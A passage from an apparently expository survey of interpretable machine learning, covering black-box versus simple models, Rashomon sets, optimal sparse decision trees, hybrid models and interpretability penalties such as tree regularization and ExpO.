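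Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He described a money-management firm that picked stocks with large neural networks. The firm explained the networks to its clients by showing them decision trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs, and this kept the clients happy. In stock prediction and credit rating, Breiman wrote, accuracy comes first and interpretability "can be finessed". The story is an unflattering early example of post-hoc explanation because it includes no check of how often the trees agreed with the networks.

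Later evidence on credit scoring favours Hoadley. In the FICO loan comparison described earlier, a readable additive model did at least as well as the black boxes. Rudin concludes that Hoadley's experience is typical of data with noisy outcomes. But she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and the modern case for Breiman's position rests mainly on those fields.

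### More computing, and models that people use anyway

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He argued that researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and general methods overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

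Sutton was writing about performance, but his argument also applies to interpretability. Forcing a model to reason through concepts that people can name, or through only a few connections, also imposes a human design on it. If Sutton is right, such a model could fall further behind unconstrained ones as computing power grows. Advocates of interpretable training can reply that the constraint was never meant to improve performance, but this helps only if people choose the constrained model, and they have reasons not to. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that explanations that highlight a few features are popular partly because they seem to let practitioners use models of any complexity and still meet legal duties to give reasons.

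Even some researchers who train models for interpretability see doing so as a drawback. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trains language models in which most weights are zero, so that the circuits inside them are small. In its announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team calls these models extremely expensive to train and run, and says the method is unlikely ever to be used to pretrain frontier models directly. Gao has said he thinks of interpretable pretraining as a downside that the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. For now, then, anyone who wants to understand a frontier language model has to study one that its developers trained for other purposes.

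### Tracing circuits in an ordinary language model

How much researchers can learn by studying a trained network depends on the parts they divide it into. Neurons are the obvious choice, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers came to see neurons as unreadable and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network, trained to represent the first network's activity as a few active features from a much larger set. SAEs require extra training and reproduce the original activity only approximately.

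Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the extra network may be unnecessary. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, sentence beginnings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" and not "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the neurons with the largest contributions and fixed all the others at their average activity. They then measured how much of the preference survived:

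faithfulness = (P(circuit) − P(none)) ÷ (P(full) − P(none))

Here P is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and "none" means every neuron is fixed at its average. If P is 5 for the full model, 1 for none and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.95. The reverse test, completeness, switches off the circuit and keeps everything else. A good circuit scores close to 0 on this test.

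About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which matches SAE features. Much of the improvement came from measuring the neurons before the network mixes their signals together. This gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the output of each block of neurons after the mixing, as earlier comparisons had done. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap, and it needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

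The team also traced how a chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

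This is progress for post-hoc explanation, because it requires no change to training and the adjustments confirm that the neurons affect the answer. But the comparison is with SAEs, which are also a post-hoc method, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are as readable as models trained to be sparse. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas example, the readable explanation covers 23 of 257 neurons.

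Understanding a whole network is much harder than tracing how it does one task. In August 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described an attempt to understand a whole one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters by rewriting it as about 331 million direct connections between recognisable parts, such as words and features. Many of these connections are by-products of squeezing so many into a small network. For example, the strongest connection from the word fragment "IN" to a next fragment favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect barely changed the model's performance, but it still left about 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the model.

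### Equally accurate models with contradictory explanations

The main objection to this position, which better tools do not remove, is that an explanation may depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to train. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often this happens on three credit and insurance data sets. For each data set, they trained 1,224 models of three kinds, from logistic regression to deep networks, and kept the 36 that scored best on validation data. They also trained 100 copies of the best design that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

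They explained each prediction with Shapley values. This method replaces a person's value for one feature with a reference value, in many combinations with the other features, and averages the change in predicted risk. Two explanations contradict each other if a feature raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other. The table shows how likely two models' explanations were to contradict each other on at least one feature in either one's top five.

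| Data set | Best models of several kinds | Same design, different seed |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 54.9% | 9.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 29.0% | 10.4% |
| Safe Driver | 23.6% | 0.6% |

An applicant could learn that her existing lines of credit counted against her, when an equally good model would have counted them in her favour. The two models might give her the same score. On two of the three data sets, disagreement between predictions was almost unrelated to disagreement between explanations, so a lender could not find the affected applicants by looking for scores that differed between models.

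Correlated features are one cause. Suppose income and savings, measured on the same scale, are nearly equal for almost everyone. A model that computes 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings will make nearly the same predictions as one that computes 1.2 × income − 0.2 × savings, but savings help an applicant in the first model and hurt her in the second. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that models of different kinds can agree less about feature contributions than models of the same kind do. The gap depends on how the features interact, and more data does not close it.

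This is a problem for Breiman, who wanted accurate models because they reveal how nature works. As *But Are You Sure?* puts it, explaining one model "may reveal little about the process the model is approximating". But choosing an interpretable model does not avoid the problem, because both formulas in the income example are readable. Breiman used the same problem to argue against simple models. With 30 features there are about 140,000 possible five-feature regressions, and he noted that many usually come within 1% of the best while differing on which features matter.

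He suggested combining many competing models as a remedy, and *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that the explanations of such combinations are more consistent. Rudin, who rejects black boxes for noisy data, also prefers to measure a feature's importance across many good models. Both sides therefore have reason to distrust a single model as evidence about the world.

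### Explaining the model in use

The usual reply to the objection is that people often want to know about a particular model, not about the world. A rejected applicant wants to know why this lender's model rejected her, not what an unused model would have computed. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) notes that picking one model gives each person a definite score, which others can then analyse. Two contradictory explanations can both be faithful if they describe different models. Brunet and colleagues accept that the variation may simply result from high-fidelity explanations.

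The same reply works for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that equally good models can differ in their internal mechanisms, so edits based on an explanation of one may not work on another. It proposes training every model with the same library of concepts. But an engineer who wants to correct one deployed model needs to know only that model's mechanism, and two models with a shared library could still give the same concept different weights.

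The reply requires the explanation to be stable for the model in question, which is not guaranteed. SHAP, the most common software for Shapley values, estimates them by random sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that its explanations can differ substantially from run to run even when the model, the person and the prediction stay the same. Brunet and colleagues had avoided this variation by reusing the same samples for every model, so the contradictions they found are in addition to it.

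Lenders also replace their models. Hoadley reported that Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months. An applicant who spends a year closing lines of credit because of an explanation may then be scored by a new model in which having them raises her score. Brunet and colleagues recommend telling people exactly what an explanation covers, which here would mean stating the model's version and how long the lender expects to use it.

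According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, audits under European data-protection law typically check a model's accuracy and report its SHAP values, without checking whether the explanation would differ for another accurate model. If the SHAP values are stable, such an audit may be enough to establish what a lender's model did, but it cannot establish that the data supported the reason given to an applicant.

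## The case for choosing the simplest of the equally accurate models

When several models predict equally well, a lender can look for one that people can read and use it, instead of trying to explain whichever one it happened to train. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends this for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, which usually means a table with columns such as age or number of missed payments. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes it a rule, for high-stakes decisions, to always try to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.

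### Rudin's objections and proposals

Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation is partly logical. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it. An explanation that is simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and users usually can't tell which ones.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions while misdescribing how the model calculates them. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was one of the linear model's terms, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear approximation to a nonlinear score can give weight to race even if the score does not use it.

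Her alternative is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

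On the Broward County data, this list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

However, the comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Matching COMPAS therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy from using a secret model, but leaves open whether a complex model would be more accurate. For evidence on complex models, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as interpretable ones.

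She makes two policy proposals. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would have to try those methods.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time to build, but she considers this a smaller burden than a flawed decision about someone's liberty or health. Rudin and colleagues (2024) allow exceptions for tasks where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where building an interpretable model is impractical. They also advise practitioners to train black boxes first to find out what accuracy is achievable, then try to match it with an interpretable model.

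### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

The theoretical case rests on how many good models there are. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a model class F, for a tolerance θ (theta), as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where L is the training loss and f̂ (f-hat) is the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F, so it is the fraction of models in the class that are good enough. If F contained only the three trees A, B and C from the earlier example, with errors of 8%, 9% and 12%, a tolerance of two points would give a Rashomon set of A and B and a ratio of 2/3. Choosing the model with the fewest leaves from the set is the tolerance rule described earlier.

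If 5% of the models in a large class are good enough, a random draw of 100 will include at least one good model with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 0.994. If only 0.1% are good enough, the probability falls to about 0.095. Semenova and her co-authors use this calculation to show why a large set of good models should help. If the simple models were a random sample of the complex ones, even a modest number of them would almost certainly include a good one.

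But simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues (2019) call the example artificial. Straight lines, for instance, share properties that most curves lack. If every good model for a problem bends sharply, no straight line is good, however many there are.

Their main theorem replaces random sampling with two assumptions. The first is that the loss is smooth, so two models with similar outputs have similar losses. The second is that the simple class covers the complex one, meaning every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ (delta) of it. If the Rashomon set, viewed as a region in the space of all models, is big enough to hold four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, so at least four simple models are also accurate. A bigger region holds more balls and therefore guarantees more simple models that are accurate.

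The argument depends heavily on the covering assumption, which is that every good model has a simple model close to it. Given that assumption, it is not surprising that some simple models are good. The size of the set of good models matters because a larger set has more room to include the simple neighbour. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the wide range of methods and data used in practice.

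The ratio is also hard to compare across model classes because it depends on how many bad models each class contains. Allowing deeper trees adds far more bad trees than good ones, so the ratio falls even though the class still contains every good small tree.

Practitioners can instead look for indirect signs that the Rashomon set is large. If logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network all score about the same without overfitting, the set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues also plotted error against the Rashomon ratio for 52 public datasets, using deeper and deeper trees or polynomials of increasing degree. On all 52, the error first fell while the ratio stayed about the same or rose, then levelled off as the ratio shrank. The bend between these two phases was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

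### Why noisy data favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why there are so many good models in areas such as lending and criminal justice. Outcomes in these areas are noisy. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether he finds a job the following year, which is not in the data.

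The argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. A model with 10% error has a loss variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 per case. If 20% of the labels flip at random, its error rises to 26% and its variance to about 0.19.
2. With a more variable loss, training error becomes a worse guide to error on new data, so complex models overfit more.
3. An analyst notices the overfitting in cross-validation and moves to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
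4. A larger fraction of the models in the simpler class are good, so an even simpler one may be among them.

Random flips also narrow the differences between models' error rates. A second model's error would rise from 15% to 29%, which reduces the gap between the two models from five points to three. With a tolerance of four points, the noise would bring the second model into the Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues (2023) tested parts of this argument by flipping labels in real datasets. As the noise increased, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. On 12 datasets, the number of near-optimal trees of depth four increased on average as the share of flipped labels rose to 25%. They prove the fourth step for decision trees, under assumptions about the features and leaves, and a version of the whole argument for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.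 They say the evidence for the general link between noise and the Rashomon set is mostly experimental.

Steps 2 and 3 also depend on how much data there is. In the bound that supports step 2, the main term shrinks as the square root of the number of training cases grows. A bank with ten million loans can therefore use a more complex model than one with ten thousand, even if the borrowers are equally unpredictable. Noise makes simple models competitive when data is limited, but this argument doesn't guarantee that they stay competitive as the data grows.

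### Finding the best small tree

A good simple model still has to be found, even when a theorem guarantees that one exists. Finding a good decision tree is hard because a split that looks poor at first can make later splits very good, and the number of possible trees grows enormously with the number of features. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes GOSDT, the algorithm that found the nine-leaf tree in the earlier Monk 2 example. GOSDT minimises the training loss plus a penalty of λ for each leaf, without trying every tree.

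GOSDT first turns each numerical feature into yes-or-no questions, such as "is age above 24.5?", with one question for every gap between values in the data. It then treats finding the best tree for each group of cases as a subproblem. Splitting a group with a question creates two smaller subproblems. GOSDT identifies a subproblem by the cases in it, so if two sequences of questions lead to the same group, it solves that subproblem only once.

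The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound for every subproblem. The upper bound is the score of the best tree it has found so far, and the lower bound is a score that no tree could beat. As it explores, the upper bounds fall and the lower bounds rise. When they meet for the whole dataset, the algorithm has proved that its tree is the best one for that λ.

The bounds also let GOSDT skip most of the search. Suppose λ, the penalty per leaf, is 0.01 and the best complete tree so far has 20% error and 5 leaves, for a score of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A partly built tree already has 8 leaves, and the leaves that the algorithm has decided not to split further misclassify 18% of all cases. Even if further splits classified the remaining cases perfectly, the score would be at least 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. GOSDT can therefore discard this tree and every tree that extends it. It can also ignore all trees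 with 25 or more leaves, because their leaf penalties alone reach 0.25.

*Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) shows that the same framework works for trees that predict a number. It computes the lower bound by clustering the outcomes. A tree with five leaves can make only five different predictions, so it can't do better than the best five values someone could choose after seeing every outcome.

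Shortcuts that speed up the search for an optimal tree can undermine the proof that it is optimal. Some earlier methods did not consider a split between two neighbouring cases with the same label. Lin and colleagues built a small dataset on which this rule lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. A newer shortcut uses a black-box boosted-tree model to guess which splits to consider. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) reports that, with such guesses, GOSDT matched the accuracy of a commercial optimal-tree product on the COMPAS and FICO data in less time. The resulting tree is certain to be the best only among trees that the guesses allow.

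### Finding all the good trees

TreeFARMS, which Xin and colleagues published in 2022, returns every near-optimal tree instead of one. It searches much as GOSDT does but discards less. If the best score is 0.25 and the tolerance is 0.02, it can drop a partial tree only when its lower bound is above 0.27, so it has to keep the partial tree in the example, which has a bound of 0.26.

Once a user has the full set, a program can apply extra requirements by going through the list and keeping the trees that comply. A hospital might want predicted risk never to fall as blood pressure rises, or a court might want similar error rates for men and women. Normally, each new requirement means setting up and solving a new optimisation problem. Rudin and colleagues (2024) report that CART rarely produces a tree that belongs to the set, even after many runs on different subsamples of the data. This supports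 Rudin's complaint that Breiman judged all trees by CART's results.

TreeFARMS defines "near-optimal" by training error plus a penalty for each leaf, so the trees in the set may perform differently on new data. Someone who picks a favourite from a thousand of them still needs to test it on cases that played no part in the choice.

### Boosted additive models

Like a tree, a GAM is readable. A doctor can look at a single curve to see how predicted risk changes with age. The explainable boosting machine is a popular way to train a GAM. It starts with a flat curve for each feature and cycles through the features, often thousands of times. At each step, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using only one feature, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. At the end, the small trees for age add up to a single curve for age, and the program can throw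 the trees away.

A standard extension adds a few pairwise terms, such as age combined with blood pressure, which users can view as heat maps. Because the algorithm cycles through the features in small steps, it tends to split an effect between two correlated features. This is tidier than giving one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, as in the earlier income and savings example, but the split is a convention of the algorithm, not evidence about which feature matters.

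GAMs and trees can reach nearly the same accuracy in very different ways. Rudin and colleagues (2024) fitted a sparse GAM with 11 features and no interactions to the FICO loan data. Its accuracy was 72.3%, almost the same as that of the seven-leaf tree, which relies entirely on interactions.

### Searching across kinds of model

TreeFARMS covers only trees, and similar tools cover only GAMs or scoring systems, but practitioners rarely know in advance which kind of model suits their data. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends the Rashomon set to several kinds of model and their hyperparameters, the settings, such as tree depth, that the user fixes before training. The name combines "Rashomon" with CASH, short for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation.

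No program can list such a set exactly, so their algorithm, TruVaRImp, starts from a large pool of candidate settings and trains only some of them. A statistical model predicts an error range for each of the others. Suppose the lowest achievable error is between 19% and 20%, and the tolerance is two percentage points. The cut-off is then between 21% and 22%. A candidate with a predicted error of 19.5% to 20.5% is in the set, one with 24% to 27% is out, and one with 20% to 23% is undecided. The algorithm next trains the candidate that will most reduce the uncertainty about the undecided ones and about the lowest achievable error.

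In tests on nine datasets, TruVaRImp matched or outperformed alternatives such as random sampling. Ewald and colleagues also found that a feature's importance could vary substantially between kinds of model, so interpreting only trees may give a misleading picture of the data.

This kind of search would help with Rudin's proposed ban, which depends on whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A small tree in the set would show that one does. If the set contains none, a GOSDT-style search might still find a better tree, because this kind of search covers only the models that ordinary training produces under the settings in the pool.

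### Choosing from a Pareto front

The methods so far look for simple models within a fixed tolerance, whereas multi-objective search leaves the tolerance open. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) applied this search to boosted trees in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. They measured interpretability by counting the features a model uses, the pairs of features that interact, and the features whose effect changes direction.

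Their program keeps a population of configurations. Each specifies the usual training settings, which features the model may use, which of them may interact, and which must have an effect that only rises or only falls as the feature increases. The program trains and scores each configuration, favours those that no other configuration beats on every measure, and combines and alters them to make new ones. It returns an approximate Pareto front.

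The practitioner might then see that a model with four features and no interactions is one point less accurate than a model with twelve features and nine interactions, and decide whether the simplicity is worth the lost point, without having to set λ beforehand. The search can also return compromises that no value of λ would select, like the nine-leaf tree in the earlier example. Its weakness is that the chosen counts may not reflect how easy a model is to understand. For example, four obscure laboratory measurements may be harder for a doctor to follow than eight familiar ones.

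### Letting experts choose

Although a program can count a model's features, an expert has to judge whether the model makes medical sense. Rudin and colleagues (2024) report that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see, because they can see what is wrong with it. The researchers call the slow cycle of complaint and retraining the "interaction bottleneck", and suggest that experts browse the Rashomon set instead. One tool, TimberTrek, displays 1,365 near-optimal trees for the COMPAS data as a diagram of rings, grouped by their first splits. *VAR* (2025) describes another tool, which plots each model as a dot so that developers can compare, for example, how 152 trees perform when some data is missing.

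Rudin came to this view while working on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that went back to the 19th century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came after power engineers read the simple models and pointed out errors in the data and in the team's assumptions. In Rudin's view, interpretability made the final system more accurate. No parallel team worked with a black box, so it is unclear how much of the gain the engineers would have achieved without the simple models.

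The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk is the best-known case of an expert catching a flaw. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on records of pneumonia patients. A neural network was the most accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because a rule-based model had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

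Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using a boosted GAM with some pairwise terms. It predicted about as well as black boxes such as random forests. Its plot for asthma showed the dangerous pattern directly, and its plots for some other chronic conditions showed similar patterns. Doctors could correct each pattern by changing only its plot. A tool called GAM Changer now lets experts do this by dragging the curves on a screen.

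Deleting the asthma column before training would have been less effective, because the model could have learned the same effect from other features common among asthma patients. Keeping the column puts the effect where people can see and remove it. But doctors can't learn from the data what to replace it with. Setting the effect of asthma to zero treats these patients like everyone else, which probably still underestimates the risk for a patient who does not receive the extra care.

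In the 1990s, having a readable model alongside the network was enough for the researchers to notice a problem, as defenders of black boxes could point out. But the readable model gave them no way to repair the network, so they had to abandon their most accurate model.

Letting an expert choose among a thousand equally accurate trees is also risky, because she will probably find one that agrees with what she already believes. Its accuracy will seem to confirm her belief, but it doesn't, since the other 999 trees are just as accurate.

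### Hybrid models and who receives the readable decisions

If no simple model is accurate enough for every case, one may still be accurate enough for most. A hybrid model applies simple rules where it can and sends the remaining cases to a black box. One hybrid for the COMPAS data predicts no rearrest for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, has two more rules of this kind, and passes everyone else to a random forest. Its transparency is the share of cases that the rules decide, from 0 for a pure black box to 1 for a fully interpretable model.

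In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) examined which people get readable decisions. If rules decide 60% of cases for one group and 35% for another, the coverage gap is 0.25. They trained about 10,000 hybrid models with each of four methods on data about rearrest, income and employment, then measured the coverage gaps by age, gender and race among the most accurate models.

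In several settings the gap came close to 1.0, meaning that rules decided nearly every case in one group while nearly everyone in another went to the black box. Gaps were usually largest at middling transparency, partly because a model that sends everyone to the same component has no gap. In the COMPAS results for one of the methods, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than other groups. Individual assignments were also somewhat arbitrary, since at middling transparency the same person could get a rule from one model and the black box from another that was equally accurate.

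Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the gaps with little effect on accuracy or on the number of rules. They added a constraint during training that limited the gap to five percentage points, and the gap shrank on new data too. Among the most transparent models from one method, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 also reduced the difference between groups in true positive rates from about 0.25 to about 0.18.

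However, coverage is not always an advantage. The measure counts harsh and lenient rules equally, so a group may have high coverage because the rules readily predict rearrest for its members, though a defendant in that group at least knows which rule to challenge.

### The objection about images and language

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data and from small model classes such as trees, rule lists and GAMs. Critics can reasonably question whether it applies to the neural networks that recognise images or write text, since nobody has built a tree that performs as well on those tasks.

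Rudin accepts the limit and attributes it to noise. A photograph usually contains enough information to determine its label, as in the earlier chair example, so very complex networks can keep improving. Loan default and rearrest are noisy outcomes, and she argues that complex networks have made little difference in predicting them because the noise prevents it. On this view, images and tabular data pose different kinds of problem, and success on one is weak evidence about the other.

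The distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems is useful but incomplete. Handwritten digits have almost no noise, yet Rudin and colleagues (2024) note that almost any method does well on them because the classes are so far apart. Language is a harder case for the theory. Rudin classes it as non-noisy, but language models train by predicting the next word, and many sentences have several reasonable continuations. The task is therefore noisy in her sense, but the best models for it are still enormous.

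Noise alone does not establish that a simple model will be good enough. The theory also requires a class of simple models that can closely approximate the good complex ones, and no one has found such a class for text. Noise has less effect on overfitting as the dataset grows, and language models train on vast amounts of text.

For images, Rudin suggests widening the definition of interpretability. She argues that developers can build some forms of it into a neural network without losing accuracy, for example by having the network base its predictions on comparisons with past cases. Such a network is far too large to read as a whole, so the aim becomes to train a large model that shows the reasons for its predictions, rather than to select a small one.

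## The case for adding explanation quality to the training loss

A practitioner who needs the accuracy of a large neural network can keep the network and change its training loss. In the penalty form described earlier, the loss becomes L(f) + λ·K(f), where K measures how poor the network's explanations are. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, note that a deep network can often reach similar accuracy with different weights. If so, a penalty may lead training to weights that make the network understandable to people while reducing accuracy only slightly.

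Optimising K requires calculating how it changes when each weight changes slightly, and most measures of interpretability don't allow this. The number of leaves in a decision tree changes in jumps, and nobody can calculate how a user's response time depends on one weight among thousands. Researchers found several ways around the problem between 2017 and 2019, mostly using small networks.

### Penalising the use of irrelevant features

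Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as the explanation. For each input feature, such as a pixel, the input gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature changes. An expert marks the features that should not matter for a given example, and training minimises

Σ −log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here A is 1 for a marked feature and 0 otherwise, g is the gradient of the model's summed log-probabilities with respect to that feature, and the last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ. Most of the experiments used λ₁ = 1,000. At that setting, a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.02 adds 0.4 to the loss, while an unmarked pixel adds nothing. The input gradient depends on the weights, so a program can differentiate it again, this time with respect to the weights, and the optimiser can use the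 result to reduce the penalty.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because an important feature can have a tiny gradient when the model's confidence is already very high, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

Their main test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. A network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored 99.6% on these training images and only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its ordinary level.

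Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing λ₁, would fail here. Validation images normally come from the same source as the training images, so they would contain the same misleading squares, and a network that used them would score better. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. The user therefore has to trust the expert's marks over the held-out accuracy.

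Marking examples may not take much work. In another test, two rules separated the classes equally well, one based on an image's corner pixels and one on its top row. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Teaching it the top-row rule took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

If no expert is available, the method can search for alternative models by training a network, marking the features with the largest gradients, training another network that has to avoid them, and repeating. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy. This procedure explores the Rashomon set of a neural network, and as with decision trees, somebody still has to judge which of the accurate models relies on the most sensible features.

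The penalty can only discourage the network from relying on a feature. In the pneumonia case, penalising the gradient for asthma would be much like deleting the asthma column. At best the network would ignore asthma, and it would not learn to treat it as a danger.

### Training a network that a small tree can mimic

Wu and colleagues wanted doctors to be able to work through a prediction by hand, which a list of relevant features doesn't allow. Their penalty, tree regularization, measures how large a decision tree has to be to imitate the network:

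1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions and prune it.
3. Count the questions that each example passes through in the tree, and take the average.

If 80% of patients reach a leaf after two questions and 20% after six, the average path length is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to counting the tree's nodes, because most patients may follow short paths even when a few unusual ones need long paths.

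Path length has no useful gradient, so they trained a second, smaller network to estimate it from all the main network's weights. This surrogate learned from pairs of weight settings and true path lengths, typically 100 pairs for the real datasets. Some of the settings came from recent stages of training, and others were random. The optimiser then differentiated the surrogate's estimate in place of the true path length.

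Wu and colleagues tested tree regularization on recurrent networks, which read a patient's measurements in time order. One dataset covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. For networks that a decision tree could imitate with an average of 2 to 10 questions, tree regularization raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10 over standard penalties on the weights. Ordinary decision trees of similar size were also usually less accurate than the tree-regularized networks.

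A sepsis specialist thought the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation was sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for predicting death in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure, which led to hypotheses about what was missing from the data.

But the AUC measures the network's predictions, not those of the tree that the doctor reads. The tree and the network agreed on between 81% and 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the tree gave a different answer from the network for about one patient in five. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) explains that the accuracy setting for fitting the tree stays fixed during training, to force the tree to model the network well. This limits the disagreement but doesn't remove it, so Rudin's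 objection to post-hoc explanations still applies.

Wu and colleagues grew the ordinary trees in their comparison with scikit-learn's standard method, so an optimal tree of the same size might have narrowed the gap. Rudin found the same weakness in Breiman's comparison.

### Rewarding explanations that match the network

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduces ExpO, a method that trains models directly for explanation fidelity. ExpO is meant for tools such as LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered inputs. If the network's output curves sharply near an input, no linear formula will fit well there, so ExpO trains the network to be closer to linear around each training example.

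For each example, ExpO samples nearby points, runs the network on them and finds the linear formula that best fits the outputs. The penalty is the average squared error of that formula. Every step is differentiable, including the fitting, so the optimiser can adjust the network's weights to reduce the error. ExpO must sample at least as many points as there are features, because a linear formula can fit fewer points perfectly, which would make the penalty zero. A version that needs less computation alters one randomly chosen feature at a time. ExpO can also penalise instability, meaning outputs that vary a lot between nearby inputs.

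The table compares normal training with ExpO on some of the datasets. Explanation error is the squared error of LIME's formula around test cases, so lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Prediction error, normal | Prediction error, ExpO | Explanation error, normal | Explanation error, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
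| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

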